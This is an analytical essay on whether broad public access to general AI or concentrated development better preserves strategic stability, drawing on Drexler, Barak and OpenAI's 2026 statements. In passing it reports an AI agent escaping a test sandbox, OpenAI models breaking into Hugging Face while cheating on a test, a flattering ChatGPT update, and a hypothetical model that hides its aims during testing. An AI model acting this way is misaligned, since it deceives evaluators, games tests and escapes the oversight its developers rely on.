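# Broad Public Access to General AI Compared with Concentrated Development: Effects on Strategic Stability

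## What is being compared: access, development and strategic stability

General AI means an AI system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. A system that matches people across nearly all of it is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far beyond human ability is called superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AGI could have consequences as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Some officials already treat AGI as a matter of military power. In 2024 a commission that reports to the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire it.

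Under broad access, most people and organisations can use general AI systems close to the strongest that exist. Under concentrated development, one developer, or a few acting together, builds the strongest systems and decides who may use them. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about which approach leaves the world safer and which makes a war between major powers less likely.

### Builders, users and the off switch

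Broad access and concentrated development can coexist, because the first concerns who uses AI and the second concerns who builds it. A single company could build the strongest model and sell it to everyone. Public debate often conflates access with development. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four goals behind calls to "democratise" the technology: wider use, wider development, wider distribution of profits, and a wider say in governance. They warn that these goals can conflict and that easier access is not the same as democratisation. The facts that matter most for war and peace are how many parties develop the strongest AI, how many may use it, and who can switch it off.

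A developer's choice of how to release a model largely determines who may use it and who can later stop them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits Solaiman with the usual description of these choices as a gradient from fully closed to fully open, where each point trades control against openness. At the closed end is the internal-only model, which the developer uses only within its own organisation. Vetted access opens a model only to approved people or organisations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) bases this option on biomedical archives such as UK Biobank, because they admit trusted researchers and hold them to security standards.

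A commercial service, or hosted model, runs on the provider's computers and carries out customers' instructions within limits that the provider sets. Customers reach it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own needs. The provider keeps control throughout and can watch patterns of use, update safety filters, cut off a customer or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes.

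With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that training produces) and then copy, alter and run the model on their own machines. Nobody can recall the model after that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. It distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because a developer may publish the weights but keep back the training code and data. Licence terms do little to control how people use the model. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that users put Meta's models to military purposes that the licence expressly forbade. Watermarks in the weights, and tests that infer which model a copy descends from, can help investigators trace misuse. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a user can defeat both with some effort, and neither stops a copy from running.

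Each arrangement is possible with one developer at the frontier or with several.

| Arrangement | Who may use the model | Who can end its use | With one leading developer | With several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | The developer's own staff | The developer | One organisation alone has the strongest AI | Several organisations have it and outsiders have none |
| Vetted access | Approved persons or organisations | The developer, while the model stays on its computers | One supplier picks who gets the strongest AI | An applicant whom one developer refuses can try another |
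| Hosted service | Any customer who keeps the provider's rules | The provider, for one customer or for all | Everyone depends on one supplier | Customers can change supplier |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody | One source, many independent copies | Many sources, many independent copies |

The power to shut a model down can also be separate from the ability to use it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed AI chip with a built-in processor that can prove to outsiders what the chip has computed, or block computations that break agreed rules. With such chips, a leading state could irrevocably share a model with other states, which could run it in complete privacy but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards. Alternatively, each bloc of states could hold the power to disable much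 of the others' AI computing, or all the blocs could put frontier development into one joint project. Aarne and Petrie call these ideas radical and speculative, but the proposals show that a model can have many users, and no single party in control of shutting it down, without anyone publishing its weights.

### Strategic stability

The term "strategic stability" comes from Cold War nuclear planning. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of US-Soviet arms control, traces it to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. Schelling and Halperin worried that a war could start that neither side wanted. If the side that fires first can destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground, each government has a reason to fire at the first serious alarm, and each knows that the other does too. They called a situation stable when the reasons against starting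 a war outweigh the reasons for it on both sides, and when that balance is "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations".

Later writers divided the idea in two. Crisis stability means that neither side gains much by striking first when tension is high, and arms-race stability means that neither gains much by hurrying to build more or better weapons. Strategic stability combines the two, so that no power has a strong reason to strike first or to rush its arms development. The way to achieve it was to give both sides weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. A missile shield can therefore be destabilising, since a state that expects to block the few weapons its victim has left has less to fear from attacking.

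The 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* commits the two countries to removing incentives for a nuclear first strike and to giving priority to highly survivable weapons. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), it is still the only formal agreement on strategic stability.

However, the shared wording hid a disagreement. By US estimates for 1980, the Soviet Union kept 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, many of them in fixed silos that accurate American warheads could increasingly threaten. The United States kept 24% on land and 50% on submarines, which are hard to find. *Negotiating Primacy* describes how American officials used the language of stability to seek cuts in heavy Soviet missiles while leaving their own advanced weapons mostly unconstrained. Soviet officials used the same language to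 oppose those weapons and American missile defence. A government that calls a rival's AI programme destabilising is using a term that each superpower once applied to the other's weapons.

Chinese strategists speak of asymmetric strategic stability, which, as Katzke and Futerman explain, rests on each power remaining vulnerable to the other, though their arsenals may be very unequal. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* examines what could upset this stability. An American first strike would destroy most of China's nuclear weapons, so the United States would need only a small number of interceptors to stop the rest. When so few weapons would survive, a fairly modest technical gain by the stronger side can matter a great deal, and some analysts fear that AI will provide one, for instance by finding submarines and mobile launchers.

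Writers on AI use "stability" more loosely. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, mostly mean the absence of conflict between states, but the volume's editors add that AGI may also affect economic and institutional stability. In the same collection, James Fearon worries less about great-power war than about individuals and small groups who could misuse AI to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Katzke and Futerman start from the first-strike problem and add the dangers that the developers lose control of the AI and that the few people in charge of it stage a coup. Rendall and colleagues see the risks of a race as being overtaken by a rival, war, and humanity losing control.

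There is good reason to keep the narrow meaning of strategic stability and to count misuse, coups and loss of control as separate harms. Wider access might make a first strike less tempting but a biological attack more likely, and a single term for both effects would hide that trade-off. Aarne and Petrie also make this distinction, and point out that an international agreement could completely solve the problem of control and still leave states afraid of a rival's sudden lead.

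### Decisive advantage, and attack against defence

That sudden lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on everyone else. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", but prefers a stricter test, under which the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.

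The advantage is always relative to what others have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that a technology able to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, an AI system that would overwhelm rivals with no AI may fall well short of dominating rivals who are a few months behind. Katzke and Futerman use the narrower idea of a decisive military advantage over other states. They think superintelligence would confer one only if military capability jumped too quickly for others to keep up and the leader could undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

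Experts disagree about whether any such lead will appear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their expectations into three doctrines. In the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power. In the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of superintelligence. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work, but no single actor prevails over all others. Many experts hedge between these doctrines.

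The expectation of a decisive advantage can by itself disturb strategic stability, because a state that believes a rival is close to such an advantage has a reason to attack before the rival gains it. This is called a preventive attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which calls the feared result a "strategic monopoly" on power, warns that some leaders may turn to preventive action. Karl Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues holds that it is leaders' beliefs about the technology that count, whether or not those beliefs are right.

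The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect against attack. A tool that makes a new pathogen cheap to design, while vaccines stay slow and expensive to develop, shifts the balance towards offence. The balance can differ from one field to another, and the same AI can shift it in both directions. Rendall and colleagues expect that AI could strengthen cyber defence and also be a potent means of breaking it. A shift towards defence is welcome against criminals and terrorists, but the example of the missile shield shows that it may not be welcome between nuclear powers.

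### Conditions in December 2026

Several developers compete at the frontier, and their hosted models reach a very large number of people. OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Three years earlier, it had 100 million weekly users. *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports about a billion monthly users each for Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant, though monthly and weekly counts are not directly comparable. Roughly nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* describes an ad-supported free tier. Most people's access to AI therefore depends on a service that its provider can withdraw.

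Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and the gap has narrowed considerably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI also hold models stronger than any they sell, and that many of their employees think these models are unsafe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays the Axios report, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, with the help of a Claude model that the company had not released. One option under consideration, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to offer such models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. Access is broad in the full sense only if the public can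 use systems close to the strongest that exist, so having a billion users is not enough to establish it. It also depends on how far ahead the internal models are, which outsiders have no good way to measure.

### The positions and where they part

Some writers and companies want wide access through commercial services, with the provider still able to watch and to cut off. Others want models that anyone can download, so that no provider holds that power. A third camp would keep the most capable AI with one developer or a few. Between these lie mixed arrangements, among them vetted access, a single trainer whose model many firms sell, and concentrated development under public scrutiny. Their supporters part on five questions:

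- Do attackers or defenders gain more when both have the same AI?
- Do many AI systems check one another, or do they go wrong together because they share a cause (a correlated failure)?
- How long does a lead last, and can its holder turn it into dominance?
- What might a sole developer do with its position?
- How do companies and rival states react to a leader, and to an offer of shared access?

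## The case for wide access through commercial services

Supporters of wide access through commercial services expect AI capability to spread so widely that nobody could use it to dominate everyone else, while providers could still cut off people who misuse it. OpenAI is the best-known company to hold this view. Much of the theory comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology who later studied AI at the University of Oxford.

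### How a hosted service carries out a task

Suppose a small clinic worries about the security of its booking software. An employee pastes the code into an app and asks for a list of weaknesses. The app sends the request to the AI provider's data centre, usually with standing instructions from the app's developer. A model there analyses the code and returns the list with suggested repairs. It then does nothing until the next request arrives.

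This is an instruction-following AI, which means its developers trained it to do what users ask within limits that the provider sets. Because instructions can conflict, the developers also train the model to put the provider's rules first, then the app maker's instructions, then the user's. If the employee asked for help breaking into a competing clinic's system, the model should refuse, even if the app maker had told it to answer every question.

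Training does not guarantee that a model will behave as intended, so providers add other safeguards. Automatic filters screen incoming requests and outgoing answers. Logs let staff look for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as a customer asking for an attack program in fifty harmless-looking pieces. Staff can then suspend the account. If the model is flawed, they can replace it for every customer at once.

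In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. In the discussion of his essay *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who has worked at OpenAI, links the incident to the deeper problem that a model's objectives of satisfying the user and following the provider's policies can conflict.

Monitoring may also become harder. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has warned that this method may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Without effective monitoring, a provider may not know when to use its off switch, which would make the switch much less useful.

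### From limited tasks to a stable balance

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing particular tasks for people. Together, these "comprehensive AI services" would cover everything that a general intelligence could do. Some services would build new services, so AI could speed up AI research enormously without any one system rewriting itself. Drexler was challenging a view made familiar by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which superintelligence is a single agent (a system that pursues goals in the world) that improves itself until nobody can stop it.

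Translation is one of Drexler's main examples. A translation system might draw on more history, psychology and chemistry than any person knows, but its task is to turn one text into another, and that task ends when the translation is finished. Acquiring money or resisting a shutdown would not improve the translation, so developers who train for quality and low cost would be training the system not to spend effort on either. He concludes that great ability does not by itself bring open-ended goals.

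On this view, commercial pressure favours AI that people can control. Customers pay for results, and a product that pursues goals other than theirs is worth less to them. Even a goal as broad as curing cancer breaks down into experiments, computer models, funding decisions and trials on patients. The law already requires people to oversee some of this work, so a company that makes oversight easier has a better product to sell.

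Drexler expects political and military leaders to keep the important decisions too. AI will take over decisions where speed matters most, as in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategy develops more slowly. The United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy provides for an immediate counterstrike. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also offer several excellent options, so leaders would lose little by choosing for themselves. This is more reassuring about wars that leaders choose than about wars that begin by accident. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in well under an hour. Military systems that react to each other at such speeds could create a crisis before anyone has chosen a strategy.

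Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers" links wide access to decisive strategic advantage. An AI that can find the flaws in almost any software has a supercapability, because its ability is enormous by present standards. It gives its owner a superpower only if others lack a similar AI to repair their software. Bostrom's definition implies that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. If many governments and companies can buy much the same services, nobody holds the corresponding superpower, and a state has less reason to launch a preventive attack on a rival that is about to improve its AI. Drexler adds that any attempt to take control of the world, even with good intentions, would probably provoke powerful opponents to act first.

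Wide access would also give defenders time. Drexler argues that services with superhuman abilities will come before dangerous superintelligent agents, or readily could, so people could use the services to prepare for the agents. He sketches how they might do it:

- AI systems compete to design attacks and defences in simulations that assume the attackers have better technology but give the defenders far greater resources.
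- Society builds the defences that succeed, with a wide margin, before anyone needs them.
- Surveillance of physical equipment sets an upper limit on what any untrusted party could do.
- Security services act when a threat approaches that limit.

Drexler wants these services to be impartial and "genuinely defensive", because deterrence today relies on offensive weapons and so feeds arms races. But a defence that only one nuclear power has, such as a missile shield, can make a first strike more tempting. His plan would therefore require rivals to gain protection at about the same time and to accept being monitored. He deliberately leaves aside how governments would agree to this. He argues much more convincingly that widely available AI makes strong defences possible than that states would build them in a safe order.

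The remaining benefit is experience. OpenAI calls its policy of releasing gradually stronger models and learning from each "iterative deployment". Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* justifies the policy as a way to avoid giving developers only one chance to get AGI right. People and governments would have time to adapt and to write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low. Drexler makes a similar point with aircraft. Small ones crashed before large ones did, so engineers learned from the smaller disasters.

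Barak adds that a developer who keeps a model in-house loses this information. He compares such models to the venomous snakes that evolved on an isolated Brazilian island, because both are dangerous in ways that are hard to predict from outside. He argues that no amount of internal testing can reproduce the complexity of real use, and cites the update that made ChatGPT flatter users as an example.

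But experience helps only if there is time to act on it before the next model arrives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" when Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The same article cites a Washington Post report that both companies still kept releasing advanced models.

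### Coping with AI in the wrong hands

Under Drexler's argument, criminals and hostile governments could still buy or build services of their own. Barak's essay addresses this problem. He assumes that developers will learn to make AI obedient, meaning that it follows the intent of its instructions even in work too complex for people to check. He also assumes that it will be faithful, meaning that people can get an accurate account of its reasoning and actions whenever they want one. He does not expect perfection. In encryption, a longer key makes an attacker's task exponentially harder, but nobody knows yet how quickly extra effort will improve reliability in AI.

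Some AI systems would still be disobedient, or would obey bad people. Barak believes that the world can handle them if responsible actors direct the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI and society works to tilt the offence-defence balance towards the defender. Hosted services help with the first condition, since a provider can see who is using its computers. But a large majority of the computing power protects people only where defenders can use it to counter attacks. For example, ninety-nine honest laboratories may not be able to undo the harm that one other laboratory does with a new pathogen.

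Barak therefore cares about the order in which people develop applications. If they use AI to strengthen software and vaccine production first, later attacks will do less harm. He suggests that companies and governments ask whether a technology would be stabilising if everyone had it, including their adversaries. The question is useful for a commercial provider because a service on general sale is available to nearly everyone.

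He does not think the market will provide enough safety on its own. Fast, wide release also makes it easier for bad actors to get AI, and competition rewards the company that releases first. Rare disasters may take years to appear and be expensive even to estimate. He proposes investing more in safety than the market would, to keep the benefits of wide release.

Perfect obedience can be dangerous when the user is a government. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and Barak doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI that could disobey orders in such a situation. Losing people like Petrov would make crises less stable, however widely AI had spread. Barak would keep people in charge of high-stakes decisions and let the technology mature in commercial use before governments rely on it. Seth Herd also writes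 about obedient AI but sees wide access as a danger, because each additional owner is another person who could order a catastrophe.

### What OpenAI said in 2026

OpenAI published its version of the argument in stages. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) contrasted a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people, which he called much better. He wrote that OpenAI wants as many people as possible to have "truly general AI". He also wanted democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, rather than AI companies alone.

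Altman did not claim that access alone would keep people safe. He expects that some models may make it easier to create a pathogen, and he wants society to prepare countermeasures that work against any pathogen. He also wants developers to use their models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He can also imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". The company could therefore restrict access and still be following its principles.

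Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the clearest statement about safety in *Built for broad benefit* (8 June 2026). They wrote that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", because more of the world could then help to build resilience. They use "resilience" to mean the organisations, systems and people that allow society to foresee, withstand and recover from disruption by AI, and compare these to the seatbelts, driving licences and crash tests that made cars suitable for mass use. They also call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier AI development when safety work needs time to catch up.

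Altman and Pachocki support their central claim with a general lesson from history, that concentrated power is fragile and shared power makes societies more resilient. They do not discuss how this would work in a crisis between nuclear states. The comparison with cars is also limited, because a car crash harms a few people at a time, which gave societies decades to add safety rules. People who favour concentrated development doubt that the worst accidents or crimes involving AI will be so small.

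On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which added a proposal to limit AI's capabilities. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed two principles for the whole industry: developers should accept limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise over time, and should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does just what they intend, if it were far beyond their understanding.

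They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. Even with such limits, they preferred an industry "in which many companies can succeed" to a race with a single winner, as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. However, Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

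The limits are compatible with wide access because they concern how strong AI becomes, not how many people use it. They are also less of a reversal than they might seem, since OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to cap yearly growth in frontier AI capability. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman wrote that the best path might be to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. OpenAI therefore supports wide access to the most powerful AI on the condition that people can control it first.

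OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide access because it sells access to AI. Altman acknowledges in *Our principles* that the company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. His warnings about AI in the hands of a few also help him against a competitor. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that people took one such warning as a reference to Amodei. Selling AI and keeping it safe have come into conflict at OpenAI before. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes how the company came to see wide release as the best way to make AI safe, and quotes a complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

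None of this refutes the argument, but it is a reason to give more weight to what OpenAI does to its own disadvantage. In September 2026, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Constantin reports that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Would equal access remove the reasons to attack?

Soon after Drexler's report appeared, a critic on the online forum LessWrong questioned whether rivals would gain capability together. The critic imagined the United States making a breakthrough in AI chips and keeping it secret. American AI would improve faster, and even if the software leaked abroad, only the United States would have the hardware to run it. Other countries would have far weaker AI services and could not deter an American attempt at domination.

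Drexler had conceded part of this, writing that rapidly accelerating progress, driven by private tools, could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate strong capabilities in a leader. Hosted services create a further inequality, because foreign customers keep their access only as long as the provider and its government allow it.

The critic's other main objection applies even if every major power has an equally good AI. Suppose each power learns from its AI that whoever attacks first is certain to win. Equal access would then give them all the same reason to strike, as when two nuclear powers have missiles that cannot survive an attack. A power that moved second might still stop the first, but perhaps only by temporarily seizing control of the world. Deterrence would also require agreement on what counts as aggression. Governments might unite against an open bid for world domination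 but disagree about how to respond to a smaller disruption.

In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) replies that no government could have the certainty that the objection assumes. It would not know what new weapons its rivals might develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides. Since nobody could rely on winning, he expects growing pressure to look for cooperative alternatives, and he wants governments to plan for them now. AI could help by rapidly designing defensive systems and methods for verifying agreements. He again presents uncertainty as a pressure towards cooperation in another later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*.

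But uncertainty can also make governments more aggressive. A government that does not know what its rival is building may decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting. Uncertainty is more likely to produce restraint when each side is confident it could survive a surprise attack and hit back.

Drexler also argues in *AI Prospects* that AI will make conquest less worthwhile, because the prospect of much greater resources can reduce the incentives for greed and conflict, even if dividing those resources remains a zero-sum game. If two powers each control half of the world economy and AI makes it ten times larger, each becomes ten times richer by keeping the peace. A power that then went to war could at most double its share, and it could lose everything. This argument is good for wealth but weaker for security, because a government that fears its rival cares about relative strength, and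 both can grow richer while one falls behind.

Wide access weakens one motive for war, the fear that a rival will soon be far ahead. It does much less to reduce the advantage of striking first, which depends on the weapons and defences that AI makes possible.

### Demand for agents, and models that stay in-house

Drexler's expectation that customers would prefer limited services has not held up completely. A LessWrong commenter objected that anyone who simply wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent free to pursue it by any means, with little supervision. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler (2023) accepted that large language models had changed the situation. He had envisioned specialised systems, but a single general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and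 that their development seemed likely.

He still argued that developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role, and that an organisation of AI systems with separate tasks is easier to direct and correct than a single powerful agent. He also still expected the main threat to come from people who use AI irresponsibly, maliciously or to gain power. That makes the provider's ability to monitor its customers more important, but it also makes the provider's own conduct matter more.

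Peter McCluskey's sympathetic review, *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), identifies another weakness in Drexler's approach, which is that it depends on fairly responsible organisations developing these services well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. Yet Drexler also estimated that affordable computers might already match the human brain in raw processing capacity, which would put powerful AI within reach of many more groups. McCluskey was about 50% confident that Drexler's approach, together with normal vigilance by developers, would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

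Learning from each release has a related weakness. It works well for failures that users can see, like the flattering chatbot, but poorly for failures that a model conceals. In the discussion of Barak's essay, a commenter argued that a very capable AI might behave well in every test while pursuing different long-term aims. Wide use would then produce reassuring evidence until it was too late. Barak agreed that developers should reach the point where nobody can provoke a model into such behaviour, even in an artificial test. He did not want AI to repeat the history of software security, which many companies neglected until scandals forced them to change.

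A provider may also choose not to sell its best model. Barak considers this one of the main dangers of a monopoly. A company far ahead of its competitors would be tempted to keep its strongest models to itself and use them to train still stronger ones. He expects competition to prevent this. If two companies have models of similar ability, the one that releases its model gains customers, attention and money, so both have a reason to release.

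Yet Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely and, according to the November Axios report, still hold back stronger models that many of their employees consider unsafe. Even under competition, then, developers may release a model only when they think they can do so safely, and the most capable models are the hardest to make safe. OpenAI also has strong reasons to use such models internally, since Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

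A long delay before release would undermine the case for commercial services, because customers might all have similar AI while the provider had something much stronger. A short delay would do little damage. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide for new readers, lists the future of economic concentration among the questions Drexler leaves underexplored. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November could help if they applied to models in training as well as models on sale, since a company could not then move far ahead in private. That would require someone outside the company to inspect its unreleased models.

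## The case for models that anyone can download

The provider of a hosted model can raise the price, change how the model behaves or close a customer's account, and its government can force it to cut customers off. Some advocates of broad access want open-weight models because nobody can take back a copy that already runs on the user's own machines.

### Access by permission

In *Owners, not renters*, Mozilla compares hosted AI to a rented home whose landlord can change the terms at any time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has fought a similar dependence before. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once had 95% of the browser market, which let Microsoft control how most people experienced the web. Firefox brought that share down to 55%. Mozilla concedes that closed AI is winning for now because it is easier to use. A developer can build a prototype on a hosted model in minutes, while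 the tools for open models are scattered across dozens of projects.

A change in a model's behaviour can be harder to notice than a higher price. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects mainly to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do advanced work only if a few companies agree. He wants a research commons with enough money and computing power for independent scientists to work at the frontier, but he does not want unconditional openness.

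Political dissidents have more to lose than researchers do. A hosted service leaves dissidents exposed because the provider keeps logs and a government can order it to close an account. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, overstates the case when it calls open-weight models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism, since activists have long managed without them.

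Some governments want independence from providers too. Lawyers who helped create free-software licences argue in the Hindustan Times article *Why India and the Global South need open-source AI* that "digital sovereignty" means the freedoms those licences grant, starting with the right to use a technology without asking for further permission.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

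Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

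The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an order to Anthropic could not restrict. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

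On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that there were about 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them.

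By then, Anthropic had added a filter to Fable 5 that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company also offered the government expanded early access to future models. OpenAI had come under pressure too when the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

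The episode is good evidence that a hosted model can become unavailable in an evening, even against the provider's wishes, but weaker evidence of how much harm that does. The suspension lasted nineteen days, and customers could use older or competing models in the meantime, so they lost only the advantage of Fable 5 over the next best model. A longer order that covered every American provider, issued during an international crisis, would do far more damage to foreign users.

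Open weights would have protected anyone who had already downloaded them, but they do not guarantee access to the next model. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, cited reports that China's commerce ministry had met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of the companies' best models. Under such a rule, existing copies would still run but would fall behind newer models.

### What the July letter claims

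On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the company's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on X. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models.

The signatories begin with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military systems, and argue that AI should develop in the same way. They also argue that the United States will lead by spreading AI through its economy, regardless of who has the best model. The comparison with software holds for cost and shared effort but less well for repairs, because nobody can read a model's weights the way programmers read source code to correct a faulty line.

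Three of the claims are economic:

- **Access.** Small companies, universities and public bodies can build on a strong model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task.
- **Competition.** Many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, which creates rivalry in chips, cloud computing and applications as well as in models.
- **Control.** Customers can keep their data, adapt the model and run it where they like, so no single provider can lock them in.

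These claims are the strongest part of the letter, although control of a model also depends on access to hardware. Many open models run on a laptop, but the latest Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters (Krikorian, 2026, *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*). Most organisations would have to rent computers to run a model of that size, and the owner of those computers could refuse to serve them. They would still be better placed than customers of a closed service, because they could move the same model to another data centre.

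The signatories concede that the main danger is that developers lose control of the weights once they release them. Modified versions are then difficult to trace or reverse. But the signatories reject a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They add that people outside a closed company cannot see how its models fail, and that reliance on a few such models creates "single points of failure". With open weights, many more researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

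Supporters of downloadable models had a recent example of trouble at a closed developer. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, while trying to cheat on an internal test. More outside scrutiny would probably uncover more faults. But it would not get every copy fixed, because the owner of a downloaded copy can ignore corrections.

In the remaining passages, the signatories ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful uses of it.

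The signatories write about American leadership, competition and security, but do not discuss the risk of war between major powers. They also do not promise to publish their best models. They expect customers to use frontier models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. If the strongest models stay closed, this pattern of use would spread useful AI very widely without giving most people anything close to the best.

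### Who signed, and what they stand to gain

The letter launched with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes SpaceX and Amazon, whose researchers' report had led to the June order. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

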